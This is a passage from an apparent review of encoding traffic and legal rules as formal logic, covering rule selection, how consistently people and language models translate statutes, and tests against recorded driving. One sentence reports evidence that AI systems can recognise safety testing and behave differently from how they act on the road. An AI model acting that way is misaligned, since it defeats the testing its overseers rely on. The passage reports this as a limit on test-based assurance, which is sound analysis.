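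McLachlan and colleagues doubt that cars should do legal reasoning at all. They argue that the languages best suited to expressing legal rules are not the ones used to run cars, and that reaching split-second decisions would take too much computing power. They prefer a tool that advises engineers during design, modelled on SmarterPrivacy, a German project on smart electricity grids. Such a tool might warn an engineer that routing credit data to an electricity supplier requires the customer's consent.

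Which rules are worth encoding depends partly on where they will be checked. A rule that is too slow to evaluate in traffic may still be useful in a design tool or in an audit after the journey. Engineers who plan to check rules only inside the moving car will reject rules that designers or auditors could use.

### Glatzki's rules for particular places

Glatzki (2023), in *Methodology for Specifying and Testing Traffic Rule Compliance for Automated Driving*, divides traffic rules by where they apply. General rules apply everywhere, such as the duty in section 1 of Germany's Road Traffic Regulation not to harm or endanger others. Local rules apply only on certain stretches of road, such as the duty in section 26 to let pedestrians cross at a pedestrian crossing. Glatzki's method covers constraints that come from fixed features of the road, such as signs and lane markings. It has five main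 steps:

1. Work out which constraints each feature of the road places on a vehicle's behaviour.
2. Express these constraints as five attributes: the speed limit, the boundaries the vehicle may cross, whether the space is reserved for others, whether overtaking is allowed, and lighting.
3. Derive the attributes for each segment of road from a detailed map, and join the segments into a specification for the area where the vehicle will operate.
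4. Turn the attributes into pass-or-fail criteria that use observable quantities. Glatzki does this for all of them except lighting.
5. Break each possible violation down into failures of the vehicle's subsystems, so that a test can help to locate the fault.

The main advantage is that engineers can transfer the method between countries. The sign for a traffic-calmed area, for example, carries different rules in Germany and Austria. Engineers can use the same attributes in both countries and change only how they derive them from the sign. Glatzki applied the method to existing maps and to test drives with a prototype, and found faults in both how the vehicle interpreted the rules and how it complied with them.

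Choosing local rules is a sensible way to get a manageable and testable set, but it leaves out section 1 and the safe-distance rule, which apply everywhere. A vehicle could therefore pass every test and still follow too closely. Local rules are also not always precise. Section 26 requires drivers to approach at a "moderate speed" when pedestrians have clearly indicated that they want to cross, and somebody has to define what counts as a moderate speed and a clear indication.

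### Rules for normal situations and principles for abnormal ones

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to handle situations that the specific rules do not cover. Usually a good decision just means following the rules, such as stopping at a red light. Occasionally a vehicle may need to override them, for instance by driving briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash.

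One proposal divides an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer handles low-level control, such as keeping the vehicle stable. The rules layer applies specific rules in situations regulators anticipated. The principles layer applies broader principles, such as protecting life, when a situation is abnormal or the rules give no acceptable answer. COLREGS, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, has a similar structure, with specific rules for encounters and a general duty of seamanship to fall back on.

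Separating the layers could also help investigators find out why a vehicle broke a rule. Fisher and colleagues contrast a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit on record with one that speeds because this seems the only way to avoid an accident. Both cases would look the same from outside, but any faults would be in different parts of the system.

The difficult part is deciding when principles may override rules. Fisher and colleagues note that under German law at the time, drivers could not break the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation, because nobody should endanger one person to save another. A principles layer that allowed speeding to save a life would have let the car break the law. Regulators would therefore have to approve both the principles and the conditions that trigger them. Recognising an abnormal situation may also be as hard as encoding good seamanship.

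Fisher and colleagues decide which properties engineers should verify by starting from how society licenses people to do the same job. A British driver, for example, must read a number plate at 20 metres, pass a theory test and drive with an examiner. Each requirement suggests a property to check in an autonomous car, such as how far away it can recognise objects. Engineers must then add the abilities that examiners take for granted in people, such as telling a child from a bin bag.

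Licensing requirements are a useful starting point because people chose them for their importance in driving, not for how easily a computer can check them. The British driving test also accounts for the severity and frequency of faults, since one serious or dangerous fault fails the candidate but up to 15 minor ones are acceptable. But examiners use judgement to decide which faults are serious, so a formal version of the test would have to reproduce that judgement or leave it to a person.

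### The criteria behind the choices

| Encoding | What people chose | What they left out | What still needs a judgement or definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barth and colleagues | 5 HIPAA and 4 GLBA clauses, as examples | The rest of both laws | – |
| DeYoung and colleagues | 84 HIPAA and 15 GLBA clauses on transmitting information | Abstract duties, such as keeping records secure | Beliefs, purposes, contents of messages |
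| Alves and colleagues | 14 junction rules | The rest of the Highway Code | What counts as a safe gap |
| Krasowski and Althoff | Encounters between two power-driven vessels on the open sea | Other vessels and waters, good seamanship | – |
| Glatzki | Constraints from fixed features of the road | General duties, including safe distance | Vague terms in local rules |

Rules were most often chosen by the area where the vehicle would operate. This explains the rules chosen for junctions, the open sea and Glatzki's maps, as well as the German motorway rules of Maierhofer and colleagues. The criterion is easy to defend as long as the vehicle stays in that area and the encoding includes the general duties that apply there.

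Legal certainty influenced some choices too. The Nationality Act appealed to its encoders partly because no court had yet interpreted it. DeYoung and colleagues included uncertain clauses, though they could not always resolve the uncertainty. For example, they found nothing in HIPAA that settles whether an agency that receives data for controlling a disease may later use it for another purpose.

Researchers probably focused on collisions partly because they cause severe harm, but none of these encodings ranks individual rules by how much harm breaking them would cause. Glatzki notes that standard risk assessments for cars give the highest severity rating to any failure to meet a legal requirement. This is a good reason to test compliance, but it doesn't help an engineer choose between a rule about headlights and one about pedestrian crossings.

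How often a rule applies had the least influence on which rules were chosen. Garg and colleagues explain that nobody can tell this without real data. Operators of large vehicle fleets could count how often each traffic rule becomes relevant. It would then be reasonable to start by encoding the rules that come up often and those whose violation could kill someone.

### Whether people encode only what is easy to measure

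The HIPAA encoding is good evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that researchers chose rules because a computer could check them. Nearly two thirds of its atoms needed human input as first written, so DeYoung and colleagues clearly did not choose clauses for that reason. Alves and colleagues also kept the safe gap rule, although they had no way to measure the gap.

But measurability still influenced which rules were left out. The encodings omit the duties to keep records secure, to avoid endangering others and to practise good seamanship, none of which describes a particular event that a program could look for in a log. People rely on these duties when no specific rule applies, and the technical standards for cars that McLachlan and colleagues found easiest to encode do not replace them.

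Five encodings are a small sample, and researchers are more likely to publish the parts of a law they managed to encode. Even so, the omissions are similar enough across medicine, roads and shipping that anyone reading a compliance report should check whether it covers the general duties.

If engineers can at least name a duty, they can keep it in the formula and mark it as unknown, as Garg and colleagues do. An auditor then gets a list of open questions instead of a misleading pass. This works well for hospital records, which people can review later, and could work for recordings of journeys, but it is much less useful while a car is driving. Garg and colleagues designed their algorithm for later audits, and say that it can serve as a monitor during operation only if the rules contain no subjective predicates or future obligations.

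## How consistently people and language models translate the same rule

Two programmers can translate the same sentence of law into programs that give different results for the same journey. If this happens often, whether a vehicle is found to comply depends partly on who wrote the checker. Several experiments have measured how much such translations differ, first among people and more recently with language models.

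### One speed limit, 52 programs

A speed limit looks like the easiest traffic rule to automate because it already contains a number. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested this in a 2013 conference paper, "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?". According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog, 52 programmers each independently wrote a program to detect speeding during an hour-long commute and issue mock tickets.

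The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks and two datasets, one of speeds recorded by a Toyota Prius's on-board computer and one of speed limits along the route. One group had to enforce the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

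The results ranged from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit, although everyone had the same speeds and limits. The programs differed because the law leaves several questions to the people who enforce it. Suppose a car records its speed once a second and spends a minute 3 mph over the limit. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 60 tickets, and one that treats an unbroken run of readings as a single offence issues one. A program with a tolerance of 5 mph, which many police officers allow, issues none. If the car slows to the limit for one second halfway through the minute, the program that counts unbroken runs issues two tickets.

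A temporal formula such as `G (speed ≤ limit)` doesn't settle how to count offences, because it is only true or false for the whole journey. Anyone who compares autonomous vehicles by violations per thousand kilometres has to make the same choice as the students.

Some students who enforced the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Hartzog, a law professor, told Ars Technica that an officer can use discretion after the event, whereas a programmer has to anticipate the circumstances. The written specification reduced mistakes but did not eliminate them. It helped because its writers had already made most of the choices, so the programmers had less law to interpret.

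### Independent encodings of copyright law

Consistency matters even more when a team divides up a long statute, because the parts have to fit together. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024) gave three legally trained research assistants the same sections of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 to encode in Turnip, a language based on defeasible deontic logic. The assistants had up to 7.5 hours a week for two weeks.

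In the first week the coders worked alone on exceptions to copyright infringement, such as fair dealing for research or study. In the second week they encoded sections on what copyright covers and what infringes it, but first spent two hours agreeing on the main predicates. The researchers then divided the number of predicates two coders shared by the average number the two had used, and did the same for rules.

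In the first week, the coders shared about 4% of their predicates and none of their rules. Much of the disagreement was only in naming. When the researchers standardised capital letters and verb tenses, removed words such as "the" and repaired rules that would not run, the overlap rose to 40% of predicates and 17% of rules.

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes a follow-up with eight law students in Dhaka, in two groups of four. The researchers taught both groups a fixed procedure: break each sentence into subject, predicate and object, identify obligations and permissions, find the "if … then" structure, then write the code. The researchers monitored the groups at first, then had them work independently. Afterwards, the researchers matched predicates and rules that meant the same thing but were worded differently.

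| | Exceptions (from section 40): predicates / rules | Rights and infringement (sections 31, 32, 36): predicates / rules |
|---|---|---|
| Three Australian coders, as written | 4% / 0% | 58% / 1% |
| Three Australian coders, after tidying | 40% / 17% | 85% / 39% |
| Two Dhaka groups, as written | 47% / 18% | 89% / 87% |
| Two Dhaka groups, matched by meaning | 58% / 38% | 98% / 97% |

The right-hand column may overstate how effective both interventions were, because in both experiments the coders had help only with sections 31, 32 and 36, not with the exceptions. Those three sections may be easier to encode consistently, since they mostly list rights and acts, while the exceptions depend on what counts as fair. The monitors may also have steered both Dhaka groups towards the same answer. The 38% is probably a better guide to what the procedure achieves, since it comes from people who had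 learned the same method and then worked on their own.

Two programs can overlap little and still give the same verdicts. Section 31(1)(c) gives the owner of copyright in a literary work, "other than a computer program", a right concerning commercial rental. One coder wrote a single rule with the condition "not a computer program", while another wrote a general rule, an exception for computer programs, and a line giving the exception priority. Witt and colleagues consider both versions technically sound.

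The two versions differ when information is missing. In this logic, a condition counts only once someone has established it. If nobody has recorded whether the work is a computer program, the single rule yields no conclusion, whereas the general rule in the other version applies by default.

Other differences were mistakes about the law. Section 40(2) lists matters that "shall" be considered in deciding whether a use is fair, and one coder left out the obligation. One coder also combined "research or study" in a single predicate, although an Australian court has considered the two separately.

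The similarity scores count all these differences equally, so they are a poor measure of how often the programs would disagree on a real case. A better test would be to run the programs on the same cases and compare their answers, as the speeding experiment did with tickets.

Even perfect agreement would not make an encoding correct. Witt and colleagues stress that under Australia's constitution only the courts can conclusively interpret a statute, and that they do not advise in advance. In *ICAIL 2021*, the blogger gauntlet173 writes that this goes too far, because people enforce laws all the time before any court has interpreted them. In the blogger's view, courts resolve disagreements about meaning, and where nobody disagrees the accepted reading is authoritative enough.

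If that is right, having several people encode a rule independently is a practical way to find where it is unclear. When competent coders agree, there is reason to accept their reading, and a lawyer should examine the points on which they disagree. But the coders must not share the same blind spots, and three colleagues from one research project are not very independent.

### Programmers and law students build a bankruptcy tool

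Adding a lawyer to the team is the usual remedy for legal mistakes in software. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Code-ifying the Law* with 25 people in 15 teams. Five programmers worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student who had professional legal experience. Each team built a website where people answer questions about their debts to find out whether part of the US Bankruptcy Code applies.

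Bankruptcy normally cancels debts, but the chosen excerpt lists some that survive it. These include child support, alimony, debts from certain kinds of fraud, and student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Courts treat these as separate categories and assess each debt on its own, so this part has a settled meaning.

Only two of the 15 tools handled this structure correctly. One came from the nine teams without a law student, and the other from the six teams that had one. Several teams thought that people could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan, and built this into their tools. Other teams' websites stopped as soon as the user mentioned child support, so the user never learned that a student loan might be cancelled.

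The law students mostly understood the statute but had trouble conveying it. Five of the six mixed teams passed on the design in an outline or flowchart, which often left out what should happen after a particular answer. The programmers still treated it as the specification. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the one mixed team that succeeded, the law student learned how the code worked and eventually wrote instructions in an "if … else" form that the programmer could follow directly.

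"Undue hardship" caused a different problem. Most US appeals courts require debtors to show that they cannot maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to continue, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. No team without a law student used this test, although some found it online. Six copied the vague phrase into a question for the user, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out.

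All six mixed teams recognised that the phrase "minimal standard of living" was ambiguous. Five of them made the standard stricter so that a program could apply it, and the sixth told users to consult a lawyer. Many of the law students replaced the phrase with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it.

The programmers rarely noticed any of this. Fifteen of the 19 programmers were willing to let court clerks record their tool's output as the official outcome of a case, but none of the six law students were.

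Escher and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat mistranslation as an endemic feature of legal software. That is a strong conclusion to draw from students who spent about three hours on the task, including a warm-up exercise, and the researchers caution against applying the results to companies with large budgets and long timelines. The structural errors would also have been easy to find, since the researchers found them by testing made-up debtors with more than one kind of debt. A lawyer who writes twenty such test cases may therefore contribute more than one who only explains the statute to the programmer.

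### Language models as translators

A language model can translate a rule in seconds, but early systems relied on people to make up for the model's mistakes. TR2MTL, a 2024 system by Kumar Manas and colleagues, prompted a language model to reason step by step as it translated traffic rules into metric temporal logic, and kept a person involved. Zin and colleagues describe its reported accuracy on a curated set of rules as strong. Zin's group used language models in 2025 to translate traffic rules into Prolog, but people first had to resolve ambiguities and add missing context.

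The group's four-stage study of September 2026 removed this human preparation. Its twenty rules all concern the solid white line and come from German court decisions, translated into English. The model was GPT-4.1, with its settings fixed to remove randomness, and it had a list of 60 existing predicates to draw on. It translated every rule in three ways:

- From ordinary English, with 19 worked examples in the prompt. Twelve translations were correct.
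- From a restricted English similar to the Logical English that Sartor and colleagues used, also with 19 examples. Eleven were correct.
- From ordinary English in four stages, without examples. The model identified who may or must do what and under which conditions, described the scene including unstated facts, wrote the Prolog rule, and set out the result with an explanation. Fifteen were correct.

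People judged every translation, marking it correct if the code would run and was faithful to the rule, and incorrect if it was only partly right.

Twenty rules are too few to show that the four-stage prompt is the best of the three, though it may well be. It got four rules right that the plain prompt got wrong, and the reverse happened on one rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other two prompts told the model not to give explanations, so any prompt that let it reason first might have done as well as the four-stage one.

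All three methods succeeded on the same seven rules and failed on the same three. On the other ten, whether the translation was correct depended on the prompt, even though the model and the rule were the same. A developer who tried only one prompt would not know which translations another prompt would have changed.

Two of the three rules on which every method failed give drivers no instruction. One states that crossing the line does not in itself break the separate ban on overtaking. The other lets a pedestrian trust that no vehicle will come from the left in the oncoming lane. The third forbids drivers to start overtaking where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, and no translation connected the ban to the narrow lane.

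The scores also don't measure most of the legal work. The courts had already interpreted the road sign, and the model received their conclusions. One rule, for instance, already specifies that a driver must not stop with less than 3 metres between the vehicle and the line. Where a rule was still vague, the model typically produced a predicate such as `safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle)` without a distance. Zin and colleagues point out that this is faithful to the law, but it leaves the threshold undefined.

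### Which errors a better model can remove

Syntax errors are the least worrying because the computer rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, and a model can use the error message to try again. Better models also make fewer of these errors.

Logical errors produce code that runs but encodes the wrong rule. In one of the German rules, a lane is for traffic going straight ahead "or" turning left, but GPT-4.1 wrote "and" when given the plain prompt. The bankruptcy tools that made one kind of debt depend on another also had a logical error, as did translations that recorded an exception without specifying which rule takes priority.

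Zin and colleagues also found that a rule such as "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a prohibition with no end when translated into Prolog. They attribute this to Prolog's lack of built-in operators for time. But the Nationality Act program handled time by adding dates to its predicates, so a better model could avoid the problem. A different target language could too, since temporal logic has an operator for "until".

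Better models should eliminate most logical errors. GPT-4.1 was already far behind the best models when the study appeared, so its score is a poor guide to current systems. Engineers can also catch these errors without trusting the model, by running test cases or comparing the formula with a second version, as Wan and colleagues did with a state machine.

Some errors of legal interpretation come from not knowing the law, such as taking the meaning of "undue hardship" from disability law or overlooking the legal force of "shall". A model that can find and read the relevant cases should make few of these errors.

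Other differences arise because the law leaves a choice open. For example, there may be no statute or court ruling on whether a minute of speeding is one offence or sixty, or on how many metres make a safe gap. A better model could list the options, report what courts and police have done, and choose the same option every time. That would make the encodings more consistent, but it would not give the choice any legal authority. Ten copies of a model choosing a gap of 54 metres is no better evidence of what the law requires than one copy choosing it.

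Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, treats this as a case of a general problem in computer science. The programmer must make sure the program captures the letter and intent of the law, because the machine cannot reason about law.

Marking interpretive choices is a practical safeguard. The Australian coders put an asterisk in the description of any predicate that needed human interpretation, with a note on what to consult. Developers could require a language model to mark every threshold it introduces and name the source, because a fluent translation with an unmarked guess is more dangerous than one that leaves the number blank.

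### Letting the system read the law itself

Merigoux assumes a machine that cannot reason about law. A capable AI system might not need a formal rule, because it could read the legal text when a situation arises and work out what the text requires.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on designing AI systems that follow legal rules and methods. One approach is to have a system obey the rules that would apply to a person in its place. For example, a system that builds a website would respect copyright whether or not copyright law formally applies to it. Another approach is to adapt lawyers' methods of interpretation, such as reasoning from earlier decisions, for cases that the rules do not settle.

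Manas and colleagues describe an experimental driving system by Cai and colleagues in which one component retrieves the traffic laws that apply to the scene. A language model then interprets these laws and passes guidance to the software that plans the car's path. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the system finds the relevant law, determines that the car should stop, and produces an explanation in ordinary language. It also distinguishes binding laws from advice, as readers of the Highway Code must.

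The main gain is broader coverage, because a capable model could apply the general duties that formal encodings leave out, such as not endangering others. It could infer, for example, that a car should slow down for a group of small children even though no specific rule requires it. It could also apply an amended law as soon as it had the new text. When a car crosses a border, the model could switch to the other country's rules, provided it can identify which country's law applies.

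Designers still have to choose how the system interprets rules, and the options Kolt and colleagues list include following the text and following the purpose. In Fuller's example of the military truck as a war memorial in the park, a system that follows the text keeps the truck out, while one that follows the purpose probably lets it in. Whoever writes a formal rule makes this decision once, where others can inspect it, whereas a system that interprets the original rule directly in effect makes it again in each case.

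Compliance is much harder to demonstrate when a language model interprets the law itself. Model checking needs a formula, and there is none for "drives lawfully, as this model understands the law". Kolt and colleagues list the level of assurance as a design choice, between probabilistic specifications and formal guarantees. For a large model that interprets legal text, only probabilistic assurance is realistic at present, and it takes a lot of testing. If a system makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent test situations, a tester can be 95% confident that it errs in fewer than about one in 1,000. Even this holds only if the tests resemble real driving. Kolt and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can recognise when people are testing their safety. If a system does so, its good behaviour in tests may not carry over to the road.

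*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) cites research on both sides of whether language models can do the work of judges. One of the sceptical papers, by Jonathan Choi, found that models' legal judgements changed with the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. Similarly, the translations of ten German rules depended on the prompt. Newer models may be more consistent, but drivers and the manufacturers who will be liable for a manoeuvre are entitled to know beforehand whether it is legal.

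Kolt also warns that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle as AI agents start to interpret it. If every car of one make relies on the same model, a single misreading affects all of them. Formal rules have this weakness too. Errors encoded in Australia's "robodebt" system led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of wrongful welfare debts. But an outsider can find the faulty line in an encoded rule, whereas the cause of a model's misreading is much harder to find and to correct without side effects.

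A model's written reasons are useful to an investigator, but they do not fully replace a rule that people can check. They explain one decision after it is made, and they may not describe what actually produced it. A court could use them to assess whether the stated reading of the law was reasonable, but not to predict how the car would behave at the next junction.

Engineers can combine language models with formal rules. Kolt and colleagues present legal alignment as a complement to other safety methods. A language model could draft formal rules for people to review, so the final rules can still be checked. Or it could advise the car while a formal monitor blocks any manoeuvre that breaks an encoded rule. A planner by Han and colleagues, also covered in the survey by Manas and colleagues, applies a similar filter by removing overtaking from the available manoeuvres when it detects a no-passing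 zone.

In such a combination, the model can make the car more cautious than the formal rules require but never less. The car could slow down for the children, and the proof that it never exceeds the speed limit would still hold. But it could not cross a solid line to let an ambulance through unless somebody had encoded that exception. Letting the model override the monitor would solve this, but compliance would no longer be guaranteed. For a car, it seems better to encode the common emergencies as exceptions and accept that the car will sometimes obey a rule that a sensible driver would break.

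## Formal traffic rules compared with recorded driving

Researchers can test a formal rule by checking it against recordings of real traffic and counting how many drivers break it. A high count means either that many drivers break the law or that the formula misstates it, and someone usually has to examine individual cases to find out which. Esterle (2021), in *Formalizing and Modeling Traffic Rules Within Interactive Behavior Planning*, treats a violation rate close to 100% as a probable sign of a faulty formula.

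Maierhofer and colleagues formalise a German motorway rule against braking abruptly without reason. Their printed definition of unnecessary braking has the form "if the car is slowing down, then the braking is abrupt and unjustified". In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so by this definition every car that is not slowing down is braking unnecessarily, and almost every driver would break the rule. But about 95% of the recorded drivers complied, so the program that produced the results presumably used "and" instead of "if … then".

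### Motorway rules

Maierhofer and colleagues first collect the relevant passages from the StVO, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and a legal commentary, with advice from lawyers. They then restate each rule in precise ordinary language, so that lawyers can check it without reading formal logic. Finally, they define the predicates and combine them into an MTL formula.

The ban on passing on the right shows how much the later steps add. German drivers may pass a queue on its right at a slightly higher speed. The researchers count a vehicle as part of a queue if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are doing 60 km/h or less, and "slightly higher" means less than 20 km/h faster. With shorter names, the rule is:

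```
G (left_of(other, car) ∧ faster(car, other) →
     (in_queue(other) ∧ slightly_faster(car, other))
     ∨ broad_line_between(car, other)
     ∨ (on_access_ramp(car) ∧ on_main_road(other) ∧ ¬in_queue(other)))
```

A car travelling at 75 km/h may therefore pass on the right of a queue moving at 60 km/h, but a car travelling at 85 km/h may not. The last two lines cover lanes separated by a broad marking and cars speeding up on an access ramp.

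The researchers checked their rules on more than 2,500 vehicles from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each vehicle was in view for several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.9% |
| Do not pass on the right | 99.2% |
| Do not impede traffic by driving slowly | 99.8% |
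| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of these rules | 36.6% |

The perfect scores show only that the formulas raise no false alarms in ordinary traffic. They don't test whether the formulas would detect a real violation, because nobody in the recordings stopped, reversed or had to make room for an ambulance.

The individual failure rates add up to 65.3%, and 63.4% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so at most about 2% can have broken more than one. The failures were therefore spread across many drivers rather than concentrated in a reckless few, although longer recordings might have caught more drivers breaking several rules. The overlap is probably small because drivers who followed too closely were stuck behind slower traffic, while those who sped had a clear road.

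The safe-distance figure probably makes the drivers' following distances look safer than they were, because the formula assumes the short response time of an automated car. With a response time of 1 second, two cars at 30 m/s would need a gap of about 32 metres instead of 11.

### Stop signs

Mistakes about priority caused 17.6% of car accidents in Germany in 2019, slightly more than following too closely did. This is one reason why Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, extended the method to junctions in 2022. Their stop-sign rule, with shorter names, is:

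```
G (passes_stop_line ∧ stop_sign ∧ ¬traffic_light →
     O (G[0,3] (line_ahead ∧ stationary)))
```

Under the formal rule, a car must stop less than a metre before the stop line and stand still for three seconds before crossing it. The law requires drivers to stop and give way, but the researchers chose the three-second duration themselves.

In drone recordings of two German junctions, about 90% of vehicles complied with the stop-sign rule. But most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and so complied automatically. The roughly 10% that broke the rule were therefore at least about a fifth of those that did pass one. Some drivers rolled through slowly, and others stopped on the line or just beyond it.

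Almost all drivers nevertheless gave way to traffic with priority. They achieved the purpose of the stop without stopping, which Fuller would have thought relevant to whether they broke the rule. German law still requires the stop, so the formula correctly flags drivers who rolled through. Flagging a driver who stopped completely for two seconds and then gave way would be a mistake.

In the same experiments, about 18% of vehicles violated the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. These vehicles were simulated with random behaviour, so the figure is not evidence about human drivers.

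### The zipper merge

Where a lane ends, section 7(4) of the StVO requires drivers in the continuing lane to let the others in one at a time, just before the road narrows. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, wrote this rule in LTL. It involves three vehicles: i follows j in the continuing lane, and k is beside or just ahead of i in the lane that ends. In simplified form:

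```
G (zip_situation(i, k) ∧ directly_behind(i, j) →
     G (merged(i) ∧ merged(j) → ¬directly_behind(i, j)))
```

Once i and j have both passed the merging point, i must no longer be directly behind j, because k should have joined between them.

The zipper merge rule conflicts with section 18(3) of the StVO, which gives traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway the right of way. Esterle and colleagues found nothing in the StVO that makes the zipper merge an exception. Courts have held that drivers in the ending lane may not force their way in, and after a collision they often divide the blame. A programmer could resolve the conflict with one line of defeasible logic, but would have to decide which rule takes precedence, so Esterle and colleagues ask for the regulation to be clarified.

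The formal rules were tested on recordings of a German merge and a Chinese motorway merge. About 1% of vehicles at the German site violated the zipper rule. In one case, two cars were side by side, and the driver in the continuing lane sped up and passed the other car instead of leaving a gap.

Esterle later repeated the analysis with 483 German and 3,178 Chinese vehicles. The two studies show how much a violation rate depends on what is counted. In the first, drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead for about 8% of the time at the German site and about 4% at the Chinese site. In the second, 27 to 32% of vehicles were too close at least once. Similarly, about a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the car behind, but the rate per vehicle was only 6 to 10%, because vehicles that never changed lanes counted as compliant.

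The highest violation rate came from applying the German rule on keeping to the rightmost lane to the Chinese site, where about 85% of vehicles did not always follow it. Esterle offers three explanations: Chinese law may not contain the rule, people there may have a different idea of how dense traffic must be to suspend it, or drivers may consider it unimportant. If Chinese law does not contain the rule, most of these drivers did nothing wrong.

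### Thresholds taken from driving data

Chinese law specifies some distances that German law leaves open. A motorway driver doing more than 100 km/h must stay at least 100 metres behind the vehicle ahead, and a slower one at least 50 metres. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, built such rules into a monitor designed to run inside an autonomous car. Other rules are vague, such as the one that a driver changing lanes must not "affect" vehicles driving normally in the new lane. For these, the researchers derived thresholds from AD4CHE, a dataset of Chinese motorway traffic that includes congested stretches.

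Yu and colleagues examined lane changes in which another vehicle was up to 30 metres behind in the new lane. Drivers mostly moved over when that vehicle was 14 to 20 metres away, and it usually slowed by less than 0.35 m/s². Yu and colleagues regard such light braking as ordinary caution, so they set the minimum distance at 14 metres. They also require the vehicles to be more than 2.3 seconds from a collision at their current speeds.

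These values suit slow traffic. At 100 km/h a car covers 14 metres in half a second. If both cars travel at that speed, the gap isn't shrinking, so the 2.3-second condition has no effect. The monitor could therefore approve a lane change that leaves the car behind with less than a third of its legal following distance.

The six-second limit on driving on a lane line is much less troubling than the 14-metre threshold, which determines how much risk a driver may impose on somebody else. Chinese law forbids motorway drivers to drive on or over the line between lanes, which taken literally would ban lane changes. Yu and colleagues allow six seconds on the line, because 99.92% of the recorded lane changes took no longer. Recorded behaviour is a sensible guide here because the limit only has to separate changing lanes from straddling them.

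When the researchers ran the monitor on part of the same dataset, they found few violations of the lane-changing and overtaking rules. This only weakly supports the thresholds, because the thresholds came from the same data. The monitor detected many more violations of the minimum speed and the following distance, both of which the law states in numbers. One car in the innermost lane was travelling at 58 km/h, where the minimum is 110 km/h. Yu and colleagues attribute these violations to congestion, in which drivers could hardly have obeyed the rules.

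Congestion can also hide mistakes in a formula. The speed rule, as Yu and colleagues print it, has conditions for the inner and middle lanes but none for the outermost lane, so a car there would fail the rule at any speed when there is no speed-limit sign. Recordings of free-flowing traffic would soon reveal this error because many lawful drivers would fail, but in a traffic jam a high failure rate looks normal.

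At a junction with traffic lights, the formula was more clearly at fault. The monitor checks whether each car stays within a "virtual lane", an arc-shaped path that an algorithm draws across the junction. Many cars failed this check because the researchers had allowed no tolerance, and they acknowledge that the lanes need improving.

### What recordings leave out

The recordings contain positions and speeds but not drivers' intentions, which matter because different rules apply to overtaking and to simply changing lanes. Yu and colleagues assume that a driver is changing lanes if the car moves sideways faster than 0.25 m/s, and overtaking if the car would also reach a slower vehicle ahead within 20 seconds. A driver who moves over to take an exit could therefore be judged by the overtaking rule.

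Formal rules can also leave out legitimate reasons for a driver's action. In the motorway rules of Maierhofer and colleagues, only another vehicle can justify hard braking, so a driver who brakes hard for a deer on an empty road violates them.

A drone also records things that a driver cannot see. German motorists must drive slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. Maierhofer and colleagues gave every vehicle a field of view of 200 metres and set the corresponding speed limit at 180 km/h. A driver whose view ends at the next bend could therefore be going far too fast and still be counted as complying. The junction rules also assume a clear view, and they leave out pedestrians and cyclists.

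Short recordings contain few rare events, so for the junction rules the researchers also built artificial scenarios, such as a driver who ignores a red light. These scenarios show that a formula handles the cases its writers thought of, but recordings are better at supplying unexpected ones. For example, while studying a zipper merge, Esterle came across a driver who crossed solid lane markings and overtook on the right.

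Esterle counts a car as in a lane if at least half of it is inside, and finds that the violation rates are sensitive to this threshold. Esterle concludes that a single violation should not determine blame, and suggests re-simulating the moments before it to see whether the driver had a lawful alternative.

### How many drivers exceed the speed limit

It is clear when a driver exceeds a posted speed limit, and official statistics show that many do. According to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025), 43% of cars in free-flowing traffic exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads in 2024, as did 44% on motorways and 9% on single carriageways with the national 60 mph limit. These figures come from sensors placed away from junctions, sharp bends, hills and speed cameras, so the shares across the whole road network are probably lower.

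Most of these drivers were only slightly over the limit. The share exceeding it by more than 10 mph was 4% on 30 mph roads and 7% on motorways.

A roadside sensor measures each driver's speed for only a moment, so the share of drivers who speed at some point is larger than the share it records speeding. In a survey of 2,053 British motorists by the road safety charity IAM RoadSmart, 61% admitted breaking a 30 mph limit in the past year. In the United States, 73% of Colorado residents say they speed on main highways at least some of the time, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Most Coloradans speed on highways, new CDOT report says* (2026).

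On 30 mph roads, 34% of articulated lorries exceeded the speed limit, but on motorways only 2% did. The Department for Transport suggests that this may be because the law requires lorries to have devices that limit them to 56 mph.

### The written rule, the courts and common practice

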